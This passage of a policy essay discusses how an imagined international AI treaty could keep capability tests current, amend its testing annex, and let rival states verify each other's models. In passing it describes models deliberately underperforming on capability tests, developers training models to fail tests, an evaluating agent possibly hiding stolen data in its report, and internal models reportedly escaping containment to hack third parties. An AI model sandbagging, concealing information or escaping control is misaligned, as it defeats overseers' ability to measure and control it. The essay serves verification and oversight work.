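| Below the compute line | The duties apply once a second run confirms the result | No duties, unless new evidence appears |

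If the treaty used only the presumption, developers could avoid it by making small models more capable, and if it used only tests, the developer of a very large model could again benefit from testing it badly. Using both puts the burden of proof on the developer for models trained with a lot of compute, which are more likely to be dangerous, and on the accuser for the rest.

An accuser could misuse the reverse route, for instance by testing a rival's small models until one passed by chance. The confirmation run would stop most such cases, and the accuser would have to share its scaffold and records so that others could repeat the test.

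A finding against a small model may also come too late if its weights are already public. The parties could add a lower compute threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, above which a developer must run an inexpensive standard test before publishing the weights. A model that passed the test would come under the treaty's duties while its developer could still withhold the weights.

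## How can testing rules in a treaty annex stay current?

The invented treaty now relies on several tests, including an inexpensive one that developers of smaller models would run before publishing the weights. The parties would have to write instructions for each test and change them much more often than the treaty itself. They could put the instructions in a testing annex, a part of the treaty that is easier to amend than the main text.

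### Why test instructions go out of date

Tasks become too easy as models improve. When Anterola and colleagues proposed The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, as a common test in July 2026, even the best models often failed it. Within months, it was too easy for newer models. Anterola and colleagues had already rejected Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, because the best models solved about 93% of it. METR's time-horizon tests also ran short of long tasks as models improved.

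An easy test can still show which models cross a low capability threshold, but not which cross a second, higher one. If heavier duties applied to models that can break into a bank, a test on small, weakly defended networks couldn't identify those models.

Published tasks also leak into the text that developers use for training, so a later model may pass because it has seen the answers. With ordinary benchmarks, the main worry is that scores become too high. A capability trigger gives developers a reason to want low scores, so a developer that knew the tasks could instead train its model to fail them. Researchers have already built models that underperform on only one kind of task.

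Testers also discover better methods. Instructions written before Project Naptime would have left out its scaffold, so a state that followed them exactly and in good faith would have reported a score that was far too low.

### What governments have agreed so far

Government testers already have a forum for comparing methods, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members confirmed its current name and a focus on measurement at a San Diego meeting in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The United Kingdom is coordinating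 it in 2026. The network publishes advice but can't order anyone to run a test.

The members have run three joint tests, mainly to study testing methods. The second, described in the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports on the third, which used AI agents. Testers from the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied the settings.

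Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. But on The Last Ones, stronger models were still improving at 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the joint test. So a limit that is ample for one model and test can be far too low for another. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one of the two models' results and hardly affected the other's.

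Software faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. The models ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, although those tasks could still be solved in other ways. In the invented treaty, a model that fails 26 of the 40 tasks needs six more successes to cross the threshold. If 40% of its failures involved such faults, about ten results would be in doubt.

Singapore led another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which AI models graded other models' behaviour. The two grading models disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time and were more lenient in most languages. An annex would therefore have to specify who or what does the grading. The published lists of participants for the second and third tests include all ten members except the United States.

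The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its founding. The guidance covers tests that software can grade automatically. Tests of agents, such as whether they can break into a computer network or self-replicate, are outside its scope, although many of its recommendations apply to those tests too. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will give agents particular attention next.

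Signatories of the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call, gave this work political support on 9 November 2026. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods that "keep pace with advances" in model capabilities. They also recognised the network's role in making results comparable and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

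Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) gives six states and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

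CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, criticised the declaration as weak. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no deadline for the common framework, no limit on model capabilities and no penalty for a signatory that does nothing. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices. The signatories have not yet written a shared test, though the declaration could still lead to one.

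### What the annex would have to specify

The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist is a reasonable starting point for the annex. According to the institute's summary, testers should establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, run a small pilot and keep the final test data separate from the data they practise on. They should look for glaring failures and fix them, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. They should also report methods that didn't work. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", which would be hard to write into a treaty.

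More precise instructions appear in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Testers should divide the tasks into three separate sets:

- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for improving prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which testers don't look at until they have finished improving their methods

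With only 40 tasks in total, the final set would contain 8 to 12, or 20% to 30%. A model that solved 4 of 8 would score 50%, but a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 16% to 84%. To keep 40 tasks for the final score, the parties would need 133 to 200 in total. The guidance calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of practice tasks matters more than their share, so the parties could manage with fewer tasks overall.

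The guidance also recommends recording the model version, the company that runs it, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The company matters because the same model can perform worse on one company's computers than on another's.

Naming a test in the annex isn't enough either, because two states could cite the same name and mean different tests. CyberGym, for example, is a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best result on the full set was about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but on a subset of the tasks and using its own software.

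These details won't all age at the same speed, so the parties could divide the rules into three layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | The capability, the duties and the right to inspect | The parties, by ratifying an amendment |
| Testing annex | The score that counts as crossing, the attempt budget, the minimum number of tasks and how long a clearance lasts | The parties, by a faster procedure |
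| Technical manual | The tasks, scaffolds, prompts and software fixes | An expert body, within weeks |

A state might object that a change is less technical than it looks. For example, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens could bring several companies' models under the treaty. That is a good reason to keep the budget in the annex, where states have a say, even if experts would prefer to adjust it themselves.

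### A common floor

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, is the most developed proposal for what such an annex might contain. It combines a minimum threshold for every company with one shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter thresholds, but none could avoid the minimum by choosing a more lenient test.

A test in the annex must meet three criteria: models haven't mastered it, independent testers can replicate its results, and it bears directly on the danger. In July, The Last Ones did well on the first and third, but nobody outside the UK institute had replicated its results. Models have since mastered it. An annex could require that tests be checked against these criteria at fixed intervals and replaced if they fail one.

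Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much harm a model might add, and how far its developer would have to restrict access to prevent it. For each kind of attack they calculate:

Expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm expected without AI, and estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime. To bring that below $1 billion, the developer's safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 68).

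The estimate assumes that cybercrime costs a total of $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the access target varies from about 7% to 0.7%. The other inputs are largely the researchers' own assumptions, and the model leaves out how AI helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues present the figures as illustrative, and their trigger doesn't depend on them.

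Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. For automated AI research, they propose measuring the rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. An annex might therefore have to start with cyberattacks and add other red lines as the evidence improves. Anterola and colleagues call their floor for cyberattacks verifiable but not yet enforceable, because no existing body could both compel the necessary audits and punish a company that fell short. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a shared minimum.

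### How other treaties update their annexes

**Chemical weapons.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, one negative vote defeats an ordinary amendment, and an amendment that passes takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Changes to the list of controlled chemicals, and most other technical changes to the annexes, follow a simpler route:

1. A state sends its proposal to the director-general of the organisation that runs the convention, who has 60 days to assess its consequences.
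2. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is final.
4. It binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces the approval, unless the Council recommends or the parties choose another period.

If the first two periods run at the same time, as the wording suggests, an unopposed change takes up to about 360 days. If even one state objects, the proposal goes to the next conference of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus, so a single state can delay a change but not veto it.

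The parties first used this procedure to extend the list after attackers used a novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of novichoks on 25 October, and Russia made its own proposal on 30 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Russia later dropped its initial objection to the other states' proposal, and the parties adopted both proposals by consensus, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list*.

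The conference approved the changes on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW (2019)). The process took 591 days from the first proposal, about seven and a half months longer than the slowest unopposed route. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) calls the outcome an "important manifestation of cooperation". Russia and the United States were able to agree on a technical list so soon after the Salisbury poisoning, which is encouraging for an AI treaty, but they needed more than a year.

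The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 2 lets the parties use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must first seek consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it.

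In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, by about ten years. It took effect in May 2008, about 14 months after the deadline for proposing it. Adding a new chemical takes a full amendment, which, unlike an adjustment, binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, another group of refrigerants, but the United States didn't ratify that amendment until 2022. An AI treaty could likewise use adjustments to make the test for an existing red line stricter, and require ratification to add a new red line.

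The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, counts a state's silence as consent to most technical amendments to its 1974 safety convention, SOLAS. Under Article VIII, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting in the agency's safety committee can adopt such an amendment. States then normally have two years to object, and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, six months after the objection period ends, it takes effect for every state that didn't object.

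The organisation adopted this system because amendments to the previous convention never received the ratifications they needed, even after years. After the September 2001 attacks, governments used tacit acceptance to introduce security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and these took effect in July 2004.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | SOLAS |
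|---|---|---|---|
| How the parties approve a change | No objections, or a conference decision | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote with two separate majorities | A two-thirds vote, then too few objections to block it |
| Can an objecting state stay out? | No | No | Yes |
| Approximate time from proposal to effect | Up to 12 months if nobody objects | At least 12 months | At least 24 months |
| Example | 19 months for novichoks | 14 months for HCFCs | Nearly 19 months after adoption for ship security |

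All three are too slow for updating the details of an AI test. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 10-fold in 12 months, 40-fold in 19 months and 100-fold in 24 months. METR's enlarged task set lasted about four months before its longest measurements became unreliable, and even an unopposed change to the list of chemical weapons could take three times as long.

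### State consent against speed

An AI treaty could use the chemical weapons procedure with shorter deadlines. Experts might have 30 days to assess a proposal, and states another 30 to object. The change could then take effect 30 days later. In those 90 days, task length would grow about 1.8-fold at the current rate, and a safety margin could reasonably cover that growth. If a state objected, the change could apply provisionally until the parties met, and lapse unless they confirmed it.

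Governments with large AI industries would have good reason to resist, because a majority of states with no frontier developers could keep tightening a test to the disadvantage of the few that have them. The Montreal Protocol's two majorities and the tonnage rule for ships both protect states with a lot at stake. An AI treaty might let states that together host more than half of the world's AI computing block a change, but the United States alone might then have a veto. Letting objectors opt out of a change, as SOLAS does, would be worse, because the state with the most capable models could keep the old, easier test.

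Domestic law can also hinder updates. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a US appeals court refused to enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide. It held that these later decisions were not law in American courts, and warned that treating them as law would raise constitutional questions about giving power to an international body. The case didn't concern adjustments, but an American government could raise the same objection to an annex that changes every 90 days. Updates are easier to defend if the treaty's main text says precisely what they may change.

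### Who appoints the experts

Experts who can rewrite a technical manual within weeks have considerable power. If governments appoint them, a state could send people whose job is to keep its own companies' models below the treaty's capability threshold. Choosing experts from industry has a similar drawback, because much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies the treaty would regulate.

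Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general appoints a Scientific Advisory Board from people nominated by the parties. Its members serve as individuals and can only advise. An AI treaty could appoint experts the same way but let them decide which tasks and scaffolds evaluators use, subject to appeal.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, sets out conditions for the independence of outside evaluators working within AI companies. The signatories say companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings. They also want several organisations to take part and to be free to explain where their conclusions differ.

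The last condition would be especially useful in a treaty. If Chinese and American experts disagreed about a scaffold, other governments could read both explanations instead of a compromise that hid the disagreement. The financial rules would be harder to apply to experts on a government's payroll, whose careers may depend on pleasing it.

### Public or secret tasks

States will want to inspect a test before they accept its legal consequences, but evaluators want to keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them or use them to learn how to make a weapon. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how much to share as a question the network's members haven't settled.

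Canada's AI Safety Institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), that evaluators should share information by default, except for dangerous material, jailbreak methods and tasks that might leak into training data. The institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the tasks, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes the opposite default for biology-related tests. Under its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, evaluators share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe.

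Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The Paris Declaration favours openness, with a public repository that could include protocols for adversarial testing. Some of those protocols could serve as instructions for attackers if published in full.

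A treaty could combine public and secret tasks. Every state would see the public tasks, which would show the test's format and difficulty, while the expert body would keep the secret tasks for the official score. If a model solved 30 of 40 public tasks but only 18 of 40 similar secret ones, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, and leaked answers would be a likely explanation. A much higher score on the secret tasks might mean that a developer had trained its model to fail the public ones.

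States could check that nobody had tampered with the secret set. Before testing started, the experts would publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of tasks. When they retired and released the tasks, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the file hadn't changed.

Secret tasks don't stay secret if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can record everything the model reads. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods for outside testing do too little to protect evaluators' privacy. Suppose the experts draw 40 tasks at random from a pool of 200 for each test. After five tests, the developer would have seen about two thirds of the pool (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The experts would have to keep writing new tasks and checking that they were as hard as the old ones.

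### Retesting models that have already passed

Suppose a model solves 18 of the 40 tasks and its developer releases it. A year later, the experts add a better scaffold to the manual, and the model would solve 24 tasks with it. The developer can argue that it followed the rules and that customers depend on the model. Other states can reply that the model is now known to be dangerous.

Shipping rules often exempt existing ships from new construction standards or give their owners extra time. Permanently exempting existing models from new testing rules would be a mistake, because a model can become more dangerous when somebody publishes a better scaffold, while a ship doesn't become more dangerous when engineers learn to build better ones. AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time.

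Retesting every model after every correction would be wasteful, however. The network's guidance recommends numbering versions of a test so that a reader can tell a major redesign from a small addition or a bug fix. The treaty could give these numbers legal effect:

| Change to the test | Example | Which models to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Repairing a practice network that sometimes crashes | Those whose result the bug could have changed |
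| Small addition | Five new tasks of the same kind | Those that scored close to the line |
| Major redesign | A much better scaffold or a larger token budget | Every cleared model still in use |

At the assumed price of $40,000 for a full test, retesting 20 models twice a year would cost $1.6 million, which the parties could share or charge to the developers. A developer that had to restrict a product it was already selling would bear a larger cost. In fairness to that developer, the treaty should start the new duties on the date of the new result and not treat the earlier release as a breach. Otherwise developers would have a strong reason to lobby against every improvement to the test.

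If a retest finds that a model crosses the capability threshold after its weights are public, the treaty could still require the developer to notify other states, which could then warn the operators of vulnerable networks. The treaty would need to list the duties that make sense at that stage.

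## Could rival states test each other's models?

An annex can set out how to test a model, but a tester from a rival state also needs access to it. Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese company's report that its newest model solves only 14 of the invented treaty's 40 tasks. American testers would want the weights so that they could fine-tune the model and find out whether better elicitation would bring it to 20. China won't hand them over, because the Americans could then copy the model and use it however they liked.

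The Americans would have secrets to protect too. Their best scaffold and training data would probably make many models, including other Chinese ones, better at breaking into networks. The tasks could also reveal what American agencies know. If a practice network contained an unpublished software flaw, Chinese engineers could find it in the test records, fix it in their own systems and look for it in American ones.

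### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can learn with different kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send a model requests and read its replies. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, which allows stronger attacks and fine-tuning. Auditors can also get information about how the developer trained and tested the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should report what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results properly.

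| Access | What a rival's testers could establish | What they could still miss | What the host gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model can do at least what it did in the test | Abilities behind refusals or deliberate underperformance | Replies that the rival could use to train its own models |
| Fine-tuning through a service | What the permitted kinds of training add | The effect of methods that the service doesn't support | The same, but with fewer refusals |
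| Full weights | The most that the testers' own methods can get | Methods that the testers don't know | The model itself, permanently |

Querying a model can be enough to prove that it has crossed a threshold, but finding nothing this way is weak evidence that it hasn't. In the sandbagging contest, the testers made little progress by prompting the models and examining their internal activity, whereas fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities. For a capability trigger, permission to train a model may therefore be more useful than permission to inspect its internals, though this is only one contest.

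One drawback of a fine-tuning service for the tester is that the company running it can read the training examples. Casper and colleagues discuss a compromise in which auditors run whatever programs they like on a model but can't copy its weights. That would protect the host, but protecting the tester too would require hiding the programs from the host.

Even query access would give the tester outputs useful for distillation. The invented treaty's full test allows 40 billion tokens, and if the model wrote a tenth of them, the tester would have 4 billion tokens of a rival's work on hacking tasks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft already strain relations between Washington and Beijing.

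The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American testers can already download and fine-tune them without asking. The best American models run only on their developers' servers. An agreement on mutual access would therefore require the United States to concede more than China, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights.

### Light tests at home, hard tests abroad

Rival testing has another problem besides access. Suppose a company in State A and a company in State B have each published the weights of their best model, so anyone can test either one. The two models are equally capable. Each solves 12 of the 40 tasks in a light test and 24 in a thorough one, and the treaty's threshold is 20. Each government wants its own company to avoid the treaty's duties and its rival's company to bear them.

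| | Tested by State A | Tested by State B |
|---|---|---|
| State A's model | 12 tasks, not crossed | 24 tasks, crossed |
| State B's model | 24 tasks, crossed | 12 tasks, not crossed |

Both governments could publish accurate records showing that they comply and their rival doesn't. They disagree about both models, and neither has lied.

The treaty could deal with this by counting the highest score that somebody else can reproduce. Both models would then exceed the threshold, and State A would gain little from testing its own model lightly, because State B would find what it had missed. But State B would have to hand over its scaffold so that others could repeat the run. If it refused, it would be making an accusation without publishing the evidence, as the United States did over the 9M729 missile. State A might deny an accusation it knew to be true, to make State B reveal its method.

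Governments do have one good reason to test their own models hard. Their armed forces, intelligence agencies and network defenders want to know what the models can do. A state might therefore run a thorough test in secret and a light one for the treaty.

Such suspicion also discourages states from making an agreement at all. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the difficulty of knowing whether an adversary will keep its word. It cites Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too.

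### Four ways to run a test

| Arrangement | What the host has to trust | What the rival has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The host tests while the rival observes | The observers won't steal anything | The host presents the right model and tries hard |
| A sealed facility holds the model and the test | The equipment won't leak the weights | The equipment won't leak the test, and the host has supplied the right model |
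| The host supplies a cryptographic proof | The proof reveals nothing about the weights | The host has chosen the right model, and the agreed test is good enough |
| A third party runs the test | The third party won't leak or misuse the weights | The third party is competent and impartial |

### Observers in the host's laboratory

Observation is the simplest arrangement, since the weights stay on site and the rival doesn't have to reveal its own methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. The proposal concerns unapproved training runs, which are easier to judge than elicitation. An inspector can see that thousands of chips are in use, but not whether the engineers know a better scaffold than the one they are using.

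The host could also present the wrong version of the model, such as a raw one that does much worse than the version its customers use. To prevent a switch, the host could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, and inspectors could check that it matches the fingerprint of the model on sale. This doesn't help if the model has no customers.

In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure a nuclear explosion, while their governments were still negotiating better verification for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In one method, the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb, and the visitors could estimate the yield from the wave's speed without learning how the bomb worked. AI testers have no comparable instrument, because they have to work with the model itself to find out what it can do.

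Some AI companies already cooperate with outside evaluators. Anthropic let METR see internal data, and OpenAI answered METR's questions. Both companies did so voluntarily, and neither had to worry that METR would pass company secrets to a hostile government.

### A sealed facility

In a sealed facility, the host would supply the model, the rival would supply the test, and only the result would leave. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, describes an ideal of this kind, in which the evaluator can't directly access the model's parameters and the developer can't know exactly which tests the evaluator runs. According to the document, secure methods are known to be possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs and do much of the engineering.

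In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) built a small prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1 inside a trusted execution environment. Such an environment is a protected part of a computer that can certify which program it is running, and the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read its contents. The design protects the model and the test data even if the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

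They have to trust the chip, however, and Chinese and American officials might each distrust a processor designed by a company from the other country. Whoever owns the building can also tamper with the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that a device costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory, could defeat such protections on Intel and AMD chips. The two states would probably need a neutral site, guards from both sides and hardware that each had inspected.

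Secrecy also makes elicitation harder. Benchmarks suit a sealed facility because the tester can write every question in advance, but elicitation requires testers to read the records of failed runs, fix what went wrong and try again. Those records would show the American testers how the Chinese model reasons and show the Chinese hosts how the Americans attack networks. If nobody may read them, the testers can't tell whether the model misunderstood the network or only ran out of tokens.

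An AI agent could do the elicitation inside the facility. It would read the records, improve the scaffold and report a single score, and the two states would then destroy everything inside. The host would have to be sure that the agent couldn't hide stolen information in its report, which is a good reason to limit the report to a number from 0 to 40. The rival would have to accept that number without seeing how the agent reached it.

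### A cryptographic proof

The host could instead keep the model on its own computers and prove mathematically that it ran the agreed test. It would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. After the test, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the rival verify that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported answers, without seeing the weights.

This already works for single calculations with fairly small models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a method that could prove one complete calculation by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If each proof took 15 minutes and covered 2,000 tokens, one attempt at testing an AI agent with 100 million tokens would need 50,000 proofs, which would take about 17 months on one machine. The invented treaty allows 400 attempts, and frontier models probably have far more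 than 13 billion parameters.

Spot checks would take less work. The host would record all 400 attempts, and inspectors would pick 60 at random for the host to repeat on equipment that both sides trusted. If the host had falsified 20 of the records, the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If it had falsified only two, the chance would be 28%, and two could be enough to turn a score of 21 into 19. Inspectors would therefore have to check many more attempts whenever a result was close to the threshold.

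Even a perfect proof of a test result would not settle the main question of elicitation, which is whether the model could have done better. It would confirm that a particular model scored 14 on a particular test, but the evaluators might not have pushed the model hard enough, or the host might have trained it to fail. Proofs are most useful once both sides have accepted the test and worry only that someone might fake the results.

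### A third party

A neutral body could take the secret weights from one side and the secret elicitation methods from the other. Of the four arrangements, this one is the best for elicitation, because the body could read the records of failed runs and keep improving its methods. This arrangement also requires the most trust, because a spy or a careless employee could leak both countries' most capable models along with instructions for making them more dangerous.

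No such body exists. The UK AI Security Institute has the skills to do some of the work, but China is unlikely to regard a close American ally as neutral. Bello reports that Finland and Norway's call for an institution that could convene states had signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission by late October. But states would need to trust an institution far more to let it hold their companies' model weights than to let it convene them. A new body would also have to recruit testers from the small group of experts that companies and national institutes already employ.

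A third party could start with less sensitive work. It might hold the secret test tasks, test open-weight models and train inspectors from both countries on the same models. If the two teams reached different scores, they could look for the reason without national pride or trade being at stake.

### What rivals could share

Rivals can work on testing methods together without testing each other's models. The Singapore conference in April 2025 drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Contributors to its consensus document included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, all acting as individuals. They compared safety research to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing to sell aircraft.

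The document treats carefully defined risk thresholds and some research on dangerous capabilities as areas of mutual interest. For example, a country that finds a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to warn others so they can reduce the danger. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share", and those methods are much of what a foreign tester would need to close the elicitation gap.

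In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) ask whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They find that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. In a testing annex, these could include rules for counting tokens, recording attempts and reporting refusals. Such rules would not help anyone attack a network, and they would prevent some disputes between honest testers who count differently.

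The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that governments can discuss their general approach to testing when direct technical exchange is too risky. It adds that the United States can't count on keeping its lead in tests and safeguards, and that China has four years of experience in regulating AI, including mandatory registration and testing of models.

A test that both sides agree to share will usually be weaker than the best methods each keeps to itself. A low score would convince neither government, since each would know of methods the test left out.

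### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States are now discussing AI risks again. After President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to open an official dialogue, ending a two-year freeze, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When President Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold the next exchange by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

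Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

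At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule governs how people use AI, so applying it doesn't require eliciting a capability. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

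Exchanging best practices is much less intrusive than letting a rival fine-tune a model, and American analysts disagree about how far the talks should go. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes two views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this would treat the talks like an arms control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo instead imagines a crisis management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines. If any red line concerned what a model can do, the governments would need a way to test for it, even without a treaty.

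The White House calls the U.S.-China talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue, according to the statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bello points out that an American executive order defines super intelligence to cover the same technologies as artificial intelligence. If the term covers every AI system, she argues, it can no longer mark the level at which more capable systems need closer checks.

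### Models that stay inside the company

All four arrangements assume that the rival knows which model to ask about. A company can use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Outsiders then can't query it, and a rival government may not know it exists.

Outsiders sometimes see only what an internal model produces. On 6 October 2026, Bello reports, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal frontier model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but doing so didn't show them what else the model could do. Bello also cites a September paper by Yoshua Bengio and others, which warns that systems that automate AI research are first used inside companies, and that the automation could happen "without external visibility".

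A model can affect outsiders without being released. The Center for American Progress refers to recent cases in which internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. An unreleased model can also help its developer build the next one, so the developer may be using the capability that most worries a rival long before there is a release to delay.

Many rules apply too late to cover models that companies don't release. The invented treaty delays a model's release, which has no effect on a company that doesn't plan to release it. Bello notes that the draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version exempted them. A treaty could close this gap by starting its duties when training ends, or when the company first gives the model to its own staff. It would also have to cover versions from partway through training, since a company could keep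 training indefinitely and say that the model wasn't finished.

The parties would then need a way to discover undeclared models. Training compute helps because large data centres are hard to hide, and a presumption based on compute applies even to models that haven't been released. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, including security features in AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. With enough of these, a state that secretly trained a model would have to evade detection by both the equipment and its own employees. But many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested, and a chip monitor can show that a company trained a large model without showing what the model can do.

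Whistleblowers could be more useful than official records for detecting under-reported results. An engineer who knows that a company got a model to complete 24 tasks but reported 12 can tell inspectors what the records would not show them. The treaty would have to protect people who report to a foreign or international inspector, but governments may want to prosecute them for espionage instead.
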